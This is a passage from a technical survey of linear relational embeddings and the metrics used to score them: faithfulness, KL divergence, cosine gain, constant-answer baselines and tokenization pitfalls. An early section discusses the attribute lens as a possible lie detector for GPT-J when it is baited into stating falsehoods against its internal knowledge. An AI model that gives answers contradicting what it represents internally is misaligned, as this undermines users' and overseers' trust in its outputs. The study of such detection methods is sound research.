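Facts that the model gets right can't separate the two measures, but a model that knows a fact and is made to give a false answer can. Hernandez and colleagues set up this situation with an application of the operator that they call the attribute lens. The lens applies the operator for one relation to any hidden state, from any layer or position, and decodes the result. For the text "Bill Bradley was a", for instance, a lens for sports and a lens for universities can be applied to the same hidden states, although the text mentions neither. (Bradley, a former senator, played basketball and studied at Princeton.)

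The baited prompts about England and Oslo were a test of this lens. Besides the prompts that state a falsehood twice, Hernandez and colleagues ran an equal number that state it once and add the instruction "Repeat exactly". The results show how often the true object came first, or among the first two or three tokens:

| Prompt | Source of the answer | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
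| Falsehood stated twice | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Falsehood stated twice | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| "Repeat exactly" | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The operator's gold accuracy is 54% on prompts with a repeated falsehood and 63% on the other kind, while the model's is near zero on both. The operator does much worse when judged by faithfulness to the model's own answers on these prompts. With a repeated falsehood, the model's accuracy is 2%, so the operator was right and the model wrong on at least 52% of prompts, and they can have agreed on at most 48%. For the other kind of prompt, the maximum agreement is 40%.

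Whether the operator has failed depends on which context it is meant to represent. It approximates the function *F*(*s*, *c*) with *c* fixed at an ordinary prompt about capitals. A baited prompt supplies a different *c*, and the method doesn't guarantee that one operator will work for both. GPT-J would have given the true answer without the bait, so 54% and 63% are also the rates at which the operator agrees with the model's *undistracted* answer. These rates are similar to its scores on ordinary facts, though the mix of relations may differ. On this reading, the operator is still about as faithful as before to the computation it was extracted from. However, it would be a bad replacement for the layers that produced "Oslo", because it leaves out whatever those layers do with the falsehood earlier in the text.

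The true object often remains readable even though the last mention of England comes after at least one statement that the capital is Oslo, which attention could have carried into the subject state. Hernandez and colleagues describe such cases as falsehoods that contradict the model's "own internal knowledge". The output also retains some trace of that knowledge, which a measure based only on the top token would not detect. The true object is among GPT-J's top three tokens in 41% of the prompts with a repeated falsehood.

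The lens is hard to use as a lie detector because it also disagrees with the model on many prompts where the model is telling the truth. Someone who doesn't know the capital of England can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the model is lying. On ordinary facts that GPT-J gets right, the operator for capitals gives a different answer 12% of the time, and the operator for company headquarters does so 79% of the time.

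## Comparing vectors, ranks and probabilities instead of top answers

Faithfulness depends only on which token scores highest. This matters most when a question has several good answers. Apples can be red or green, for example, so a model asked for their colour may score the two almost equally.

Suppose there are only three tokens, and the model gives red a score of 5.0, green 4.9 and blue 0. Operator A gives them 9, 0 and 0, and operator B gives them 4.9, 5.0 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

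| | Red | Green | Blue | Same top token as the model | Rank of "red" | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 52.3% | 47.3% | 0.4% | – | 1 | 0 |
| Operator A | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | Yes | 1 | 3.6 nats |
| Operator B | 47.3% | 52.3% | 0.4% | No | 2 | 0.005 nats |

Operator A counts as faithful even though it gives almost no probability to green, which has a probability of nearly one half in the model. Operator B counts as a failure, although each of its probabilities is within five percentage points of the model's.

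The better replacement depends on how the model produces text. If the model always outputs its top token, A leaves the answer unchanged and B changes it from "red" to "green". If the model samples from its probabilities, B behaves almost exactly like the original, while A almost never produces "green".

### Ranks and probabilities

The rank of the model's answer is its position in the operator's ordering of tokens. It separates near misses, such as a rank of 2, from complete failures, such as a rank of 20,000. But it gives A a perfect score, and it doesn't show how far a second-placed token is behind the top one. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the model's *k* highest tokens that are also among the operator's *k* highest. With *k* = 2, B scores 100%, because the order of the two tokens doesn't count.

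The KL divergence uses all the probabilities. With *p* for the model's and *q* for the operator's, it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₜ *p*ₜ ln(*p*ₜ / *q*ₜ)

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. For operator A, red contributes −0.34, green 3.91 and blue 0.01, so nearly all of the divergence comes from green. Swapping *p* and *q* reduces A's divergence to 0.65, because each token is then weighted by the operator's probability for it, and A gives green almost none.

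KL has no upper limit, and a few tokens with tiny probabilities can dominate it. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, never exceeds 1. It is 0.48 for A and 0.05 for B. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) uses both measures to compare the outputs of one model under two software implementations. It also notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparing raw scores can show differences that don't affect the probabilities.

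KL is hard to interpret when a model is almost certain of its answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which uses KL to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, found that it became unstable in such cases. A low divergence also doesn't guarantee that two systems work in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) warns that models can agree on outputs even when different parts of the input drive them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared candidate circuits (subnetworks proposed as explanations of a behaviour) and found that KL put pairs from pretrained models in the wrong order 18% to 41% of the time, depending on the intervention.

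Top-token agreement and KL have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to report both. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports both for models whose MLP layers are replaced by trained stand-ins called transcoders, although it calculates KL over only 100 tokens.

### Cosine similarity and the cosine gain

Researchers can also compare the operator's output vector with the model's before the decoder head turns either into scores. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It ignores the vectors' lengths, but this matters little here because the decoder head normalises its input.

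A more serious problem is that cosine similarity treats all directions alike, while the choice between two tokens may depend on only a few. Suppose an output state has two entries, and the decoder head outputs "trumpet" if the second is positive and "trombone" if it is negative. The states (10, 0.2) and (10, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.999 but give different answers. The states (10, 0.2) and (0.2, 10) have a similarity of 0.04, but both give "trumpet".

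Lu and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how well their ridge maps predict held-out pairs. With **s** for the subject's vector, **o** for the vector of the correct answer and **ô** for the map's prediction, the score is

cosine gain = mean of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

The second term is the similarity between the subject's vector and the answer before the map is applied. If the map raises the similarity to 0.9, the gain is 0.8 for a relation that started at 0.1 and 0.4 for one that started at 0.5. A low gain can therefore mean either that the map is poor or that the similarity was already high.

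Averaged over 28 relations, the gain ranged from 0.53 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. Among the paper's examples, the gain was 0.94 for landmarks and their countries, 0.69 for people and their fathers, and 0.62 for companies and their chief executives. The last two relations had the lowest faithfulness in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B. Although the gains and faithfulness scores come from different models and maps, they suggest that an affine map can move a vector a long way towards the right answer without getting close enough to identify it. For instance, the map may move the vector into the region where people's names lie, but not close enough to the right person. Leaving the subject's vector unchanged is also a weak baseline, because a map that always predicted the average answer vector would probably beat it.

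Even so, relations with a larger gain tend to have higher faithfulness. Across the 28 relations, Lu and colleagues found that the two had a correlation of 0.86 in Gemma-7B, 0.87 in Qwen, 0.88 in Mistral-7B and 0.90 in Llama. With each model's own chat format, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.92.

These correlations compare averages for whole relations, so they don't show whether the measures agree on single facts. For example, capitals could have an average similarity of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 90%, while chief executives have 0.6 and 10%. Similarity and faithfulness would then rise together across the two relations. But the capitals the operator gets wrong could still have the highest similarity, if its wrong answers are cities whose vectors lie close to the correct one's. The gain and the faithfulness score also come from two different maps, so the correlation is between two properties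 of a relation, not two scores for the same operator. Even across relations, a correlation of 0.88 leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained.

### Unrelated pairs as a contrast

A high cosine similarity with the right answer is less impressive if the similarity with wrong answers is just as high. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, include this contrast in their definition of linearity. Instead of mapping one word's vector onto another's, they look for two matrices, *L* and *R*, that make the sum

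*L***e**₁ + *R***e**₂

zero when two words are related and non-zero when they aren't. Without the condition on unrelated words, matrices full of zeros would fit every relation perfectly.

In practice, the method minimises the squared length of this sum over the related pairs, while requiring it to be at least 1 for every unrelated pair. The error is the average squared length for related pairs. An error of 1 would mean that this average equals the minimum allowed for an unrelated pair.

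Nedumpozhimana and colleagues extended the Bigger Analogy Test Set to at least 100 related pairs for each of its 40 relations. They created the unrelated pairs by recombining the first and second words of the related ones. They then tested GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, and two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT:

| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
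|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional (such as plurals) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational (such as adding a suffix) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic (such as antonyms) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The paper concludes that all three models encode inflection and derivation linearly. However, it reports no test on new pairs, and zero error is easy to reach on the pairs used to fit the matrices. If each related pair is given its own label vector, *L* can map the first word to the label and *R* can map the second word to minus the label, so that only related words sum to zero. Such matrices exist whenever the vectors on each side are linearly independent, which is likely when there are fewer pairs than entries in a vector. The derivational relations have at most 202 pairs, and even the GloVe vectors have 300 entries. The method would therefore probably find zero error for words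 paired at random.

Overlapping pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose the related pairs are India–Hindi, India–English and Britain–English. For all three to cancel out, the four words must share a label, so Britain–Hindi also cancels out, even though that pair is unrelated. No set of word vectors can avoid this. The study finds larger errors for relations in which words have several partners, and part of that result follows from the definition. This may also be why GloVe, which ignores context, scores almost the same as the two transformers on encyclopedic relations.

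Xia and Kalita's high scores for morphology are stronger evidence, because their operators have to reproduce a model's own predictions. A next step for the embedding study would be to fit the matrices on some pairs and test them on others, with randomly matched words as a control.

### A probe trained on the model's probabilities

Valer and colleagues call a relation linear if a linear layer followed by a softmax reproduces the model's probabilities for every subject. They take this definition from *All or None* (2025), a theoretical study of the linear properties that models with identical output probabilities must share. They call the version that compares only top answers "weak".

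Since the probe covers only a short list of answers, they rescale the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over that list. If the model gives "past" 0.6%, "present" 0.3% and "future" 0.1%, these become 60%, 30% and 10%. The comparison ignores the other 99%, so the probe can score perfectly even if the model would have chosen a word outside the list. To encourage the model to choose from the list, the prompt includes the options and asks for a one-word answer.

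The four datasets contain between 8,090 and 10,000 sentences each. The questions are which of 20 languages a sentence is in, whether its tense is past, present or future, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true ("The capital city of Laos is Vienna" is false, for example). The probe takes the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question and is trained to predict the answer the model gives when the question is included. A fifth of the sentences are held out for testing.

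For comparison, the researchers trained a random baseline on shuffled hidden states, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict only the model's top answer. The table gives the results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Agreement with the model's own top answers is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Question | Random: agreement | Random: KL | SVM: agreement | SVM: KL | KL probe: agreement | KL probe: KL |
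|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Tense | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Truth | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The SVM is a real example of an operator like A. On tense, it predicts the model's top answer almost as well as the KL probe does, but its probabilities are further from the model's than the random baseline's are. Comparing only top answers would make the SVM and the probe look nearly equal.

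Raw KL values are harder to compare between models. On the language question, the random baseline has a KL of 2.04 in Llama-3.1 but 6.16 in Gemma-2, a smaller model that tends to be much more confident in its answers. KL is higher when an approximation misses an answer the model was confident in, so the same value can be a poor result for one model and a good one for another.

A low KL can also be trivial. If the model gives nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, a probe can match them with its constants alone. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the probabilities never change. Gemma-2 scores 0.91 on the fact-or-opinion question. The probe's KL there is low, at 0.26, but the random baseline's is even lower, at 0.16.

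The results also vary by layer. In Llama-3.1, the probe predicts the model's answers about language and tense well from the early layers on, but its agreement with the model on opinion and truth peaks in the middle layers. In the last layers, KL divergence often rises again while agreement stays high, so the probe still predicts the model's top answer but matches its probabilities less well.

Changing the answer words for the truth question had little effect in Llama-3.1, where agreement stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 and KL at 0.04 for "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No". In the middle layer of Gemma-2, agreement stayed between 0.90 and 0.92, but KL fell from 0.42 for "True/False" to 0.27 for "Yes/No". Asking the language question in Italian instead of English lowered agreement from 0.98 to 0.90 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.62 to 0.51 in Gemma-2. New answer words require a new probe, so these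 tests show that each wording has its own linear readout, but not that one readout works for all of them.

### The operator's own probabilities

Hernandez and colleagues left a comparison of this kind for the Jacobian operator to future work. They suggested measuring how well the operator estimates the model's whole distribution of candidate objects. The closest published test appears to be the one by Valer and colleagues, who also calculated the KL divergence for their version of the LRE. These are the results for Gemma-2:

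| Question | Random: KL | LRE: agreement | LRE: KL | KL probe: agreement | KL probe: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.16 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| Tense | 1.70 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Truth | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The LRE does well by both measures on the truth question, which shows that averaged derivatives can reproduce both probabilities and top answers. It does much worse than the probe on tense. Its KL seems better than the probe's on the language question, but this is where the heavy bias towards Arabic and Swahili left its F1 score against the true languages at 0.01. Probabilities are easy to match when they are concentrated on the same two words for every sentence.

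This comparison still covers only two to twenty permitted answers to questions about sentences. The same method could compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary for facts such as Miles Davis playing the trumpet, because the decoder head already turns the operator's output into a probability for every token. It might need a different β, though, because Hernandez and colleagues tuned β on scores that depend only on top tokens. β scales the subject term, and changing it can make the probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which token comes first.

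## High scores that owe little to the subject

An operator can agree with a model on most subjects while using very little about any of them. Suppose a model places 140 of 200 landmarks in Europe and the other 60 in Asia. A map that outputs "Europe" for everything agrees with the model 70% of the time. An operator that scores 80% has matched 160 landmarks, only 20 more than the constant map, which left 60 to gain. It has closed a third of the gap:

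(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 1/3

The comparison is fair because an affine operator with *W* set to zero is itself a constant map.

### Constant answers

Hernandez and colleagues found that the operator for each relation consistently beat a random guess. But a random guess is easy to beat when some answers are much more common than others. Picking one of five continents at random will match the model's answer 20% of the time, even if most of the landmarks are in Europe.

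The native-language relation in the 2023 dataset has lopsided answers. In a set of 100 people that Rohweder and colleagues used for another experiment, 69 were French speakers, and OLMo-3-7B answered "French" for 65 of those. If that set is typical, always answering "French" would score about 0.65 on the relation. OLMo's operator scored 0.92, which would close roughly three quarters of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. GPT-J's operator scored 0.65, so it may have done no better than always answering "French". But the baseline comes from OLMo's answers, so a firm conclusion about GPT-J requires knowing how often GPT-J itself answers "French".

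Lu and colleagues warn that a model and a map can agree often because both keep producing the same default token. They therefore take the model's most frequent top token on the training subjects as a baseline and score it on the held-out subjects. Relative to this baseline, their ridge maps close 41% to 46% of the gap, depending on the model.

The margin is much smaller for the operators that Christ and colleagues trained on their extended set of 79 relations. On held-out subjects, the operators averaged 0.42, while always giving each relation's most frequent object averaged 0.30. The operators therefore closed 17% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. They beat the baseline in 49 relations, tied with it in 8 and did worse in 22. In those 22, training could have produced a constant map that gives the most frequent object, so the shortfall suggests that the operators overfitted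 to the training subjects. Some of the wins and losses are probably luck, because some test sets are very small. The relation for mixing colours with blue has only six pairs, so holding out a quarter of them gives one or two test subjects.

### Removing one of the two terms

Another way to measure what the subject contributes is to remove the subject term. Hernandez and colleagues did this when they tested different values of β, since β = 0 leaves only the constant. In GPT-J, mean faithfulness was 0.17 at β = 0 and 0.59 at the chosen value of 2.25, so most of the average score depends on the subject term. The standard deviation at β = 0 was 0.20, larger than the mean, so the constant alone must have scored well above 0.17 on some relations.

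The 0.17 may also understate how well a constant can score. The 2023 version of *b* has the example subjects' average contribution subtracted from it. When β is zero, that contribution is never added back, so the remaining vector may not decode to the relation's most common answer.

Rohweder and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four relations in OLMo-3-7B, with β = 3:

| Relation | Subjects | Full operator correct | Anchor alone correct |
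|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Country → largest city | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Athlete → position | 24 | 19 | 7 |
| Athlete → sport | 24 | 22 | 6 |

No single city is the capital of several countries, so a constant fails on the first two relations. It does better on athletes' positions and sports. The researchers also rebuilt the anchor 500 times from other example subjects. For positions, the constant got exactly 7 right every time, which is consistent with always producing the same common position. For sports, it got between 1 and 7 right, so a single anchor can make the constant look stronger or weaker than it usually is.

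When Xia and Kalita removed the constant term *b*, agreement fell only from 95% to 90% on morphological relations, but from 61% to 40% on the rest. The remaining agreement may not all depend on the subject, because *Ws* can also have a constant part. For example, the hidden states for different countries have a lot in common, and *W* maps the common part to the same vector each time.

A constant answer would almost always be wrong for plurals, because the 50 correct plurals in Xia and Kalita's data begin with 47 different tokens. The matrix alone also turned "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women". But the 50 answers for the prefix "over-" begin with only four different tokens. Xia and Kalita report that prefix relations, unlike most morphology, benefited considerably from the constant. A constant that supplies "over" would explain this.

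Their results on the colours of things are harder to interpret. In Llama-7B, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full operator 70%, while adding *b* to the unchanged subject state scored 45%. They take this as evidence that the approximation for colour is mainly additive. It's also possible that *b* mostly pushes the output towards a few common colours. Scoring *b* with no subject state would help separate the two explanations.

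There is a cleaner way to take the subject out. Leave both terms in place, but give the operator the average subject state s̄ of the example subjects instead of each test subject's own state:

β*W*s̄ + *b*

This control keeps only what the relation's subjects have in common. How far it scores below the ordinary operator measures how much the information specific to each subject contributes.

### Few possible answers

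If a relation has only two possible answers, always giving the more common one scores at least 50%. GPT-J's operator for whether an occupation suggests someone young or old scored 68%, which is at most 36% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

A small set of answers also helps an operator that does use the subject. The subject term only has to favour one of two words to get a person's gender right from a first name. The relation between people and their fathers has 968 different answers, so the subject term has to be far more precise. An operator could therefore score higher on the gender relation than on the father relation even if the model computed both equally linearly.

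Rohweder and colleagues found signs of this across relations. They predicted each relation's faithfulness from their entity lens, a readout of what a model is ready to say about an entity that they estimate without naming any relation. They then looked at how far the operator's actual score lay from the prediction. Relations with more subjects per object tended to lie higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60. These are the extremes:

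| Relation | Subjects per object | Faithfulness | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name → gender | 9.5 | 0.53 | +29 points |
| Person → university | 1.3 | 0.59 | +26 points |
| Landmark → continent | 189.4 | 0.92 | +24 points |
| Company → chief executive | 1.0 | 0.05 | −26 points |
| Person → mother | 1.0 | 0.07 | −30 points |
| Person → father | 1.0 | 0.07 | −38 points |

On its own, the number of subjects per object correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), possibly by chance. The size of the answer set is therefore a poor substitute for a constant-answer baseline.

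The top row shows why the baseline is still needed. The relation has 19 names and two genders, so at least ten names share a gender. If the model uses one word for each gender and classifies every name correctly, a constant map scores at least 10/19, or 0.53. The operator also scored 0.53, which is well above the prediction from the entity lens, but it may encode nothing about individual names.

### Answers that share a first token

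The university relation scores high in that table, even though the dataset has 69 universities for 91 people, because the scoring compares only first tokens. The names of 29 universities begin with "University", and OLMo-3-7B answers with that token for 54 of the 91 people.

A map that output "University" for everybody would match 54 of 91 cases, or 0.59, the same as the operator's reported faithfulness. This comparison is calculated from the published numbers and is not a finding of the paper. It doesn't prove that the operator was constant, since its 54 matches could have been for a different set of people. But the score is not evidence that the operator can tell one person's university from another's.

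Rohweder and colleagues found that parents' names collide even more often, at a rate of 61% for mothers and 58% for fathers, compared with 45% for universities. The 968 fathers' names have only 400 different first tokens in GPT-J's tokenizer. A collision can make a wrong name count as a match but never the reverse, so collisions can only inflate the 7% scores for both parents. Very short tokens cause a similar problem. The first token of Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, is the single letter "N", so an operator that outputs "N" is scored as correct.

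An operator can also score well on some relations by copying from the subject. Christ and colleagues deliberately included several of these, such as the relation between a theorem and the mathematician in its name. Copying can also work for relations that add a word ending, if the tokenizer splits the ending off, because the first token of the answer is then the subject itself. In Xia and Kalita's test of nouns ending in "-ness", the top token was the complete noun for 7 adjectives and only a stem for 35. Copying does use the subject, but it requires no information about the relation. The control is to score a rule that repeats the subject's first token.

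Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers. Letting the model finish the phrase is not enough, because an operator supplies the vector for only one token. If the model continues after "University", its own layers produce "of Oxford" or "of Chicago". It is simpler to score only the objects whose first token is unique, or to move the shared opening into the prompt so that the next token differs between answers.

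### A perfect score for a space

Rohweder and colleagues used that second remedy on two relations, presidents' birth years and election years, whose operators had at first reached a faithfulness of 1.000 in OLMo-3-7B. The model's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every year was a bare space. The model and the operator both produced the space, and the scoring counted it as agreement about the year.

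After the researchers put the space at the end of the prompt, the scores were 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. This test is still lenient, because the next token in the example is "174", which identifies the decade but not the year.

LLaMA-13B has a related problem, because its tokenizer splits years into single digits. All the birth years in the dataset begin with "1", and the election years begin with "1" or "2". Hernandez and colleagues left out both relations for that model because the task was trivial.

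A constant-answer baseline would have exposed the error in OLMo if it counted tokens, because a map that always outputs a space also scores 1.000. A baseline that counts complete years would have missed the error, because the 19 presidents have 15 different birth years and no single year is a good guess. Universities pose the same problem, since always answering "University" scores well even though no single university does. Choosing the constant from the model's top tokens, as Lu and colleagues do, is therefore safer than choosing it from the objects listed in the dataset.

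### Tuning on the subjects that count

Choosing the layer and β on the same subjects that are later scored raises the score even if the operator is no better. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations for each relation and kept the best. Suppose every combination has a 50% chance of matching the model on any subject, and that their successes are independent. The best of the 36 will then match the model on about 71% of subjects on average if there are 24 subjects, and about 54% if there are 800.

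Real combinations resemble one another, so the true inflation is smaller than that. It should still be largest for small relations. Some of the highest scores in OLMo-3-7B come from relations with only 24 subjects: 1.00 for countries and their languages, 0.92 for largest cities and 0.88 for capitals.

Xia and Kalita's scores also reflect some selection. In each of four runs, they tested seven layers and kept the best layer's result, then averaged over the runs. They set β to 7 because that value worked best on the same collection of analogies. Without the constant, β doesn't affect the top token, so tuning it could help the full operator but not the matrix alone. This tuning may explain part of the gap between 61% and 40%.

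The 2023 scores are less exposed to this problem, because Hernandez and colleagues chose layers by causality score and used one β for the whole model. Mean faithfulness was 0.59 at β values of 2.00, 2.25 and 2.50, so the exact value hardly mattered.

If a relation has hundreds of subjects, a researcher can choose the settings on one half and score the operator on the other. With 24 subjects, each half is too small, so it is better to fix one layer and one β in advance for every relation.

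### Trained operators and control tasks

A trained map can memorise its training examples. The usual safeguard for probes is the control task of Hewitt and Liang (2019), which Hernandez and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. The researcher keeps the hidden states but gives each word a random label, then trains the same kind of probe. The random labels have nothing to do with what the model represents, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. If this kind of probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the model represents.

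For a relation, the equivalent is to shuffle the objects. The dataset has 513 musicians and six instruments. A researcher could reassign the instruments at random, keeping the number of players of each the same, and train a new operator on three quarters of the musicians. The operator would probably still get almost all of those musicians right, because a matrix with 4,096 columns can fit any assignment of instruments to a few hundred musicians.

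The only useful information the shuffled operator has about the remaining musicians is how common each instrument is, so it should do no better than the best constant answer, apart from luck. If the operator trained on the real instruments does clearly better, it has learned something from the subject states that applies to new musicians.

An operator that predicts instruments from nationality would also pass the shuffle test, because shuffling the instruments breaks that link too. To rule this out, the researcher would have to compare musicians of the same nationality.

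Christ and colleagues ran a related experiment on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6". Their shared network builds each operator from a vector that represents the relation. When they replaced these vectors with random ones, the network still memorised its training pairs perfectly, but its score on new pairs fell drastically. They also gave every number a random vector. Small networks then failed to memorise the training pairs, which suggests that heavy compression limits how much an operator can memorise.

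This affects how to interpret their main compression result, that networks with under a million parameters score far higher than the Jacobian operators' 0.41. The networks were trained on the pairs they were scored on, while each Jacobian operator used eight examples. Fitted maps can lose accuracy on new pairs even with a penalty on large entries. For example, in Gemma-7B, the cosine gain of Lu and colleagues' ridge maps was 0.82 on training pairs and 0.68 on held-out ones.

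An averaged-Jacobian operator has no training labels to shuffle, but a researcher can shuffle its answers after the fact and compare the operator's answer for one subject with the model's answer for another. In the landmark example, suppose the operator says "Europe" 160 times and "Asia" 40 times. The expected agreement after shuffling is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The shuffled score is easier to beat than the constant map's 0.70. It can never exceed the best constant's score, so an operator may beat it and still do worse than a map that ignores the subject.

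### What to report with a score

A report of a faithfulness score should include at least the number of subjects tested and the score of the best constant answer on the same subjects and tokens. It should give both for each relation, because an average over relations can hide relations where the constant answer scores as well as the operator. It should also give the number of different first tokens among the model's answers, and the score when the average subject state replaces each subject's own.

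Researchers should choose the layer and β using subjects they don't score, or fix both in advance. They should score a trained operator on new subjects and report a shuffled-object control with the result.

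## Low scores and the claim that a relation is computed non-linearly

GPT-J can name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduces the model's answer for more than about four of them. They conclude that the model must use "some more complicated, non-linear decoding approach" for this relation. In their abstract, they go further and say that in such cases the knowledge is not linearly encoded in the model's representations.

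### The case for a non-linear procedure

Missing knowledge, the choice of layer and the choice of examples don't explain the low score. The dataset filter keeps only companies whose chief executive the model names correctly. The researchers tried the operator across GPT-J's layers and found none where it worked. The score also varied little over 24 random draws of the eight examples (6%, with a standard deviation of three points).

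In GPT-J, β had the same value for every relation, and that value might have suited the chief-executive relation badly. But when Rohweder and colleagues chose β and the layer separately for each relation in OLMo-3-7B, using the same subjects they then scored, the operator for chief executives still reached only 5%. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that operators extracted from examples the model gets wrong worked about as well as operators from examples it gets right, so the choice of examples seems to matter little.

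The same method reaches 88% on capitals and 95% on past tenses. If the model knows the facts in two relations but the method succeeds on only one, it is natural to look for the reason in how the model handles them.

Hernandez and colleagues also note that the relations that fail worst mostly have names of people or companies as answers, and suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. The number of answers can't fully explain the failures, though, because the antonym relation has 95 different answers and a faithfulness of 69%, while the relation between products and the companies that make them has 30 answers and a faithfulness of 31%.

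### What the failure of a tangent proves

If *F* were exactly affine in *s*, its Jacobian would be the same at every subject, and one example would be enough to recover the operator. So the failure of an average of eight Jacobians supports at least the 2023 argument's claim that *F* is not affine across those companies.

Relations that score well are also computed non-linearly. For capitals, the model's output changes about four times as much between two countries as the Jacobian predicts, so *F* is not affine there either, yet the tangents still tend to pick the right city. A low score therefore shows that the departure from linearity is large enough to change the top token, but it doesn't separate non-linear relations from linear ones. When there are hundreds of names to choose from, even a small departure can change the top token.

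The stronger claim that *no* affine map reproduces the model's answers needs different evidence. In the tanh example, a line could pass exactly through the points even though the average tangent was too flat. Similarly, a good affine map from companies to chief executives could exist without being the average of the model's derivatives.

The other maps in the 2023 comparison add little evidence on this point, because most of them could not realistically have predicted chief executives. The identity map and the translation contain no fitted matrix, and the operator on raw embeddings skips the layers that add information about the company. With only eight training pairs, the usual least-squares solution for the regression always outputs a weighted mixture of the eight training outputs. This can be enough for musicians, because there are only six instruments and the right one is probably among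 those outputs. But a company's chief executive is nearly always someone outside the eight, and a mixture of the eight executives' vectors will rarely decode to another person. The regression would therefore have failed on this relation however the model computes it.

That leaves the averaged Jacobian as the only serious candidate among the five maps.

### Maps trained on more examples

Christ and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each relation and capped its rank (the number of independent directions in which its output can vary) at a value between 2 and 100. They scored these matrices, like their shared networks, on the training pairs, so a high score on matching companies to their chief executives would show only that a matrix can store a list of companies and names.

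Christ and colleagues' tests on new subjects are more informative but less encouraging. On the original 47 relations, the shared networks did at least as well as always giving the most common answer in 34 and worse in 13, and Christ and colleagues describe the average as relatively low. One result does count against the Jacobian as an estimator. They had a network generate operators for 20 relations it had not seen in training, and in 12 of them the generated operator, made without any pairs from the relation, beat the Jacobian operator, made from eight. The scores measure agreement with the dataset rather than with the model, and the generated operators worked only where the training set included a very similar relation. Still, for those 12 relations the averaged Jacobian is clearly not the best affine map.

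Valer and colleagues trained a probe that found linear structure their version of the LRE missed, which also suggests that a low LRE score isn't enough to show that a relation is computed non-linearly. But the probe learned from thousands of sentences and chose from short lists of answers, so the result may not hold for a relation whose possible answers are hundreds of executives.

Chief executives are hard for any trained map to predict because almost every company has a different one, so a test company's answer usually won't appear in training. The map would have to learn how companies' states encode their executives in general. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of about 90 companies, according to the paper's appendix. Training on three quarters of them would provide only about 67 pairs for a matrix with more than 16 million entries. The shortage of examples would therefore be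 enough to explain a failure, while a success would be strong evidence against the 2023 conclusion.

### Facts that are rare in the training data

A relation's score may depend less on the kind of relation than on how often its facts appeared in the training data. To test this, Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and its object appear in the same training sequence, for 24 factual relations. They mainly used two OLMo models, because the developers have published enough to reconstruct every training batch in order. At each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, they could therefore extract operators from the model and count the co-occurrences up to that point.

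The main measure of the operators was the causality score, which is the share of edits that make the model give an intended new answer. The edits are computed by inverting the operator. Faithfulness scores can be misleading at early checkpoints, when the model often produces the same token for every subject.

The average number of co-occurrences had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score. The subject's frequency alone gave 0.66 and the object's 0.59. Relations usually reached a causality score above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together often enough:

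| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

A relation above the threshold was very likely to have a good operator at any stage of training, even at an early checkpoint. So a relation that looks non-linear in one model might look linear in another trained on more text about it.

Models also tend to get rare facts wrong, and in the fully trained OLMo-7B the causality score and the model's own accuracy were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. Accuracy was far above the causality score for only two relations, both rare in the data (products and their companies, and stars and their constellations), and the chief executive relation was not one of them.

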